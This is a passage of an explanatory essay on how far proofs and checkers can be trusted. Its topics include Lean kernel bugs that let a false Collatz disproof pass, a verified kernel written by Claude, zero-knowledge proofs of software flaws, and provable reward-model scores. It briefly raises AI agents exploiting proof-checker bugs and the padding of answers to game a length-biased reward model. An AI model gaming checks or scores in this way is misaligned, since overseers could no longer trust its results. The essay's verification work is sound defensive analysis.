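Users must also trust the kernel. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that he had produced with the help of AI. The kernel accepted it, but it was wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel skipped a check on one kind of definition, which made it possible to prove a contradiction and therefore any statement. The developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a small example of the bug.

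A separate checker called nanoda had also accepted the disproof, because the copy in use had an unrelated bug that its developers had fixed a week earlier. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, says he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura's conclusion is more favourable, because fooling both programs required two different bugs. The case supports using several checkers only if people keep all of them up to date.

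Faults outside the kernel can mislead readers too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in how Lean splits up text. The bug let a few meaningless lines appear on screen as a checked proof.

In response, Lean's developers now supply several checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) presents one called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could also contain mistakes, so the developers added a version in a different programming language.

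When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) lists 36 checkers for Lean, and Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unprompted. An outsider who distrusts all 36 checkers can write another, which is not possible when the evidence is a signature from one manufacturer's chip.

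Some proofs are also so large that few people own a computer that can check them, even if anyone is allowed to. The Xena post describes looking at Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at the company's request. The writer's own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### When the evidence must stay secret

Publishing the evidence is sometimes dangerous. A researcher who finds an input that lets an attacker take over a widely used program could prove that the flaw exists by publishing the input, but criminals could then use it. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the flaw exists without revealing the input. The statement being proved is that some input makes this public program do something it should never do, and the input is the witness.

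A NIWI would need no setup, but the inputs that trigger a particular flaw usually share the dangerous part, so the proof might reveal that part. A second, unrelated flaw in the program would prevent this, even if the researcher didn't know about it. But the researcher can't count on there being a second flaw, and so would need the OR technique or another way of adding witnesses.

In principle, a company could also prove in zero-knowledge that it has a Lean proof of a published theorem while keeping the Lean proof secret. The zero-knowledge proof would show that Lean's kernel accepts the secret proof. With the kernel of early July 2026, the company could have "proved" that the Collatz conjecture is false, and outsiders could not have inspected the Lean proof to find the trick. People found the kernel's bug because Kumar had published his files.

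A company that can break an encryption scheme in practice can show this more simply by decrypting a random message that an outsider has encrypted. This reveals which scheme is weak but not how the attack works. It convinces only people who trust that the outsider did not tell the company the message, unless the challenge comes from a public source of random numbers. Anthropic could not demonstrate its lattice attack on the standards this way because the attack requires far too much computation to run, so the theorem and its proof are the only evidence.

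### Claims without short evidence

For some yes-or-no questions, people know how to give short evidence for only one of the answers. Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that no two guests who have quarrelled sit together. If this is possible, a seating plan proves it. If it is impossible, there is always a ring with an odd number of guests in which each has quarrelled with the next, and that ring proves it. With three tables, this is the colouring problem from the first section. A seating plan still proves a yes, but nobody knows a kind of short evidence that can prove every no.

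Interaction can sometimes replace the missing evidence. An abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a program that decides whether two networks, G and H, have the same shape. If they do, the program can show how their points match up. If the program answers that they do not, a checker can test that answer by secretly picking G or H at random, shuffling the names of its points and asking whether the result has the same shape as G. If the networks do differ, a correct program answers yes exactly when the checker picked G. If they have the same shape, their shuffled copies look alike, so the program can only guess and is wrong half the time. After twenty rounds, a wrong answer has about a one in a million chance of going undetected. Interactive proofs also exist for the seating puzzle with three tables, but the known ones require an impractical amount of work from the prover.

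Showing that a program has no bugs is harder than showing that it has one. A single input can reveal a bug, but a program that reads 64 bits has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take 585 years. A proof can sometimes cover every input at once, as the one for con-leche does. But a correct program may have no short proof of correctness, and a proof covers only the properties someone has written down.

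Anthropic said it had found no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG regards this, together with the new theorems, as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. Anyone can check the theorems' proofs, but outsiders must rely on Anthropic's account of its unsuccessful search for attacks. CIRG therefore urges AI companies to report what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they put in.

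A provider could prove that it ran a stated search program and that the program found no bugs, but a poor search may also find none. If one input in a billion triggers a bug, 10,000 random tests have about a 0.001% chance of finding it. Even with a valid proof, the customer would still have to judge whether the search was any good.

Nobody has a test that decides whether the claim "this summary is fair" is true. A program can check that every quotation appears in the original and that the figures match. A summary of a drug trial could pass both checks and accurately list three benefits, but leave out a death. Two careful editors might also disagree about what a short summary has to include. Without an agreed relation between summaries and evidence, there is no statement to prove, so a stronger proof system cannot help.

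### Proofs about scores

Developers often handle such questions with a *reward model*, a model trained to score answers, usually on examples of what people prefer. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for proving that a secret reward model gave a certain score. In the paper's imagined marketplace, workers submit answers, one company scores them and another pays the workers according to the scores. A worker who suspects that the scoring company used a cheaper model could ask for a proof.

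The proof ties the score to a particular request, a commitment to the weights and a set of rounding rules. In tests, an ordinary proof of inference remained valid after six kinds of substitution in this surrounding information, while the system rejected all six. For reward models with 1 to 8 billion weights and texts of up to 1,024 tokens, a proof took 50 to 206 seconds to make and 2 to 5 seconds to check.

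The proof begins after the text has been converted into a list of numbers, so someone has to check separately that those numbers encode the right text. The commitments also need a trusted setup. The prototype's whole-number models picked the same answer of two as the originals in 93.5% to 99% of comparisons, so the proved score would favour the other answer in up to 6.5% of them. A blockchain contract can check a shorter proof, but that proof covers only part of the computation, and the contract's users still need an auditor to check the rest.

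Liao and colleagues say they do not prove that the reward model is well trained, unbiased or aligned with what people want. If the model gives longer answers higher scores, a worker can pad a wrong answer until it scores higher than a short correct one, and the scoring company can still give a valid proof of both scores.
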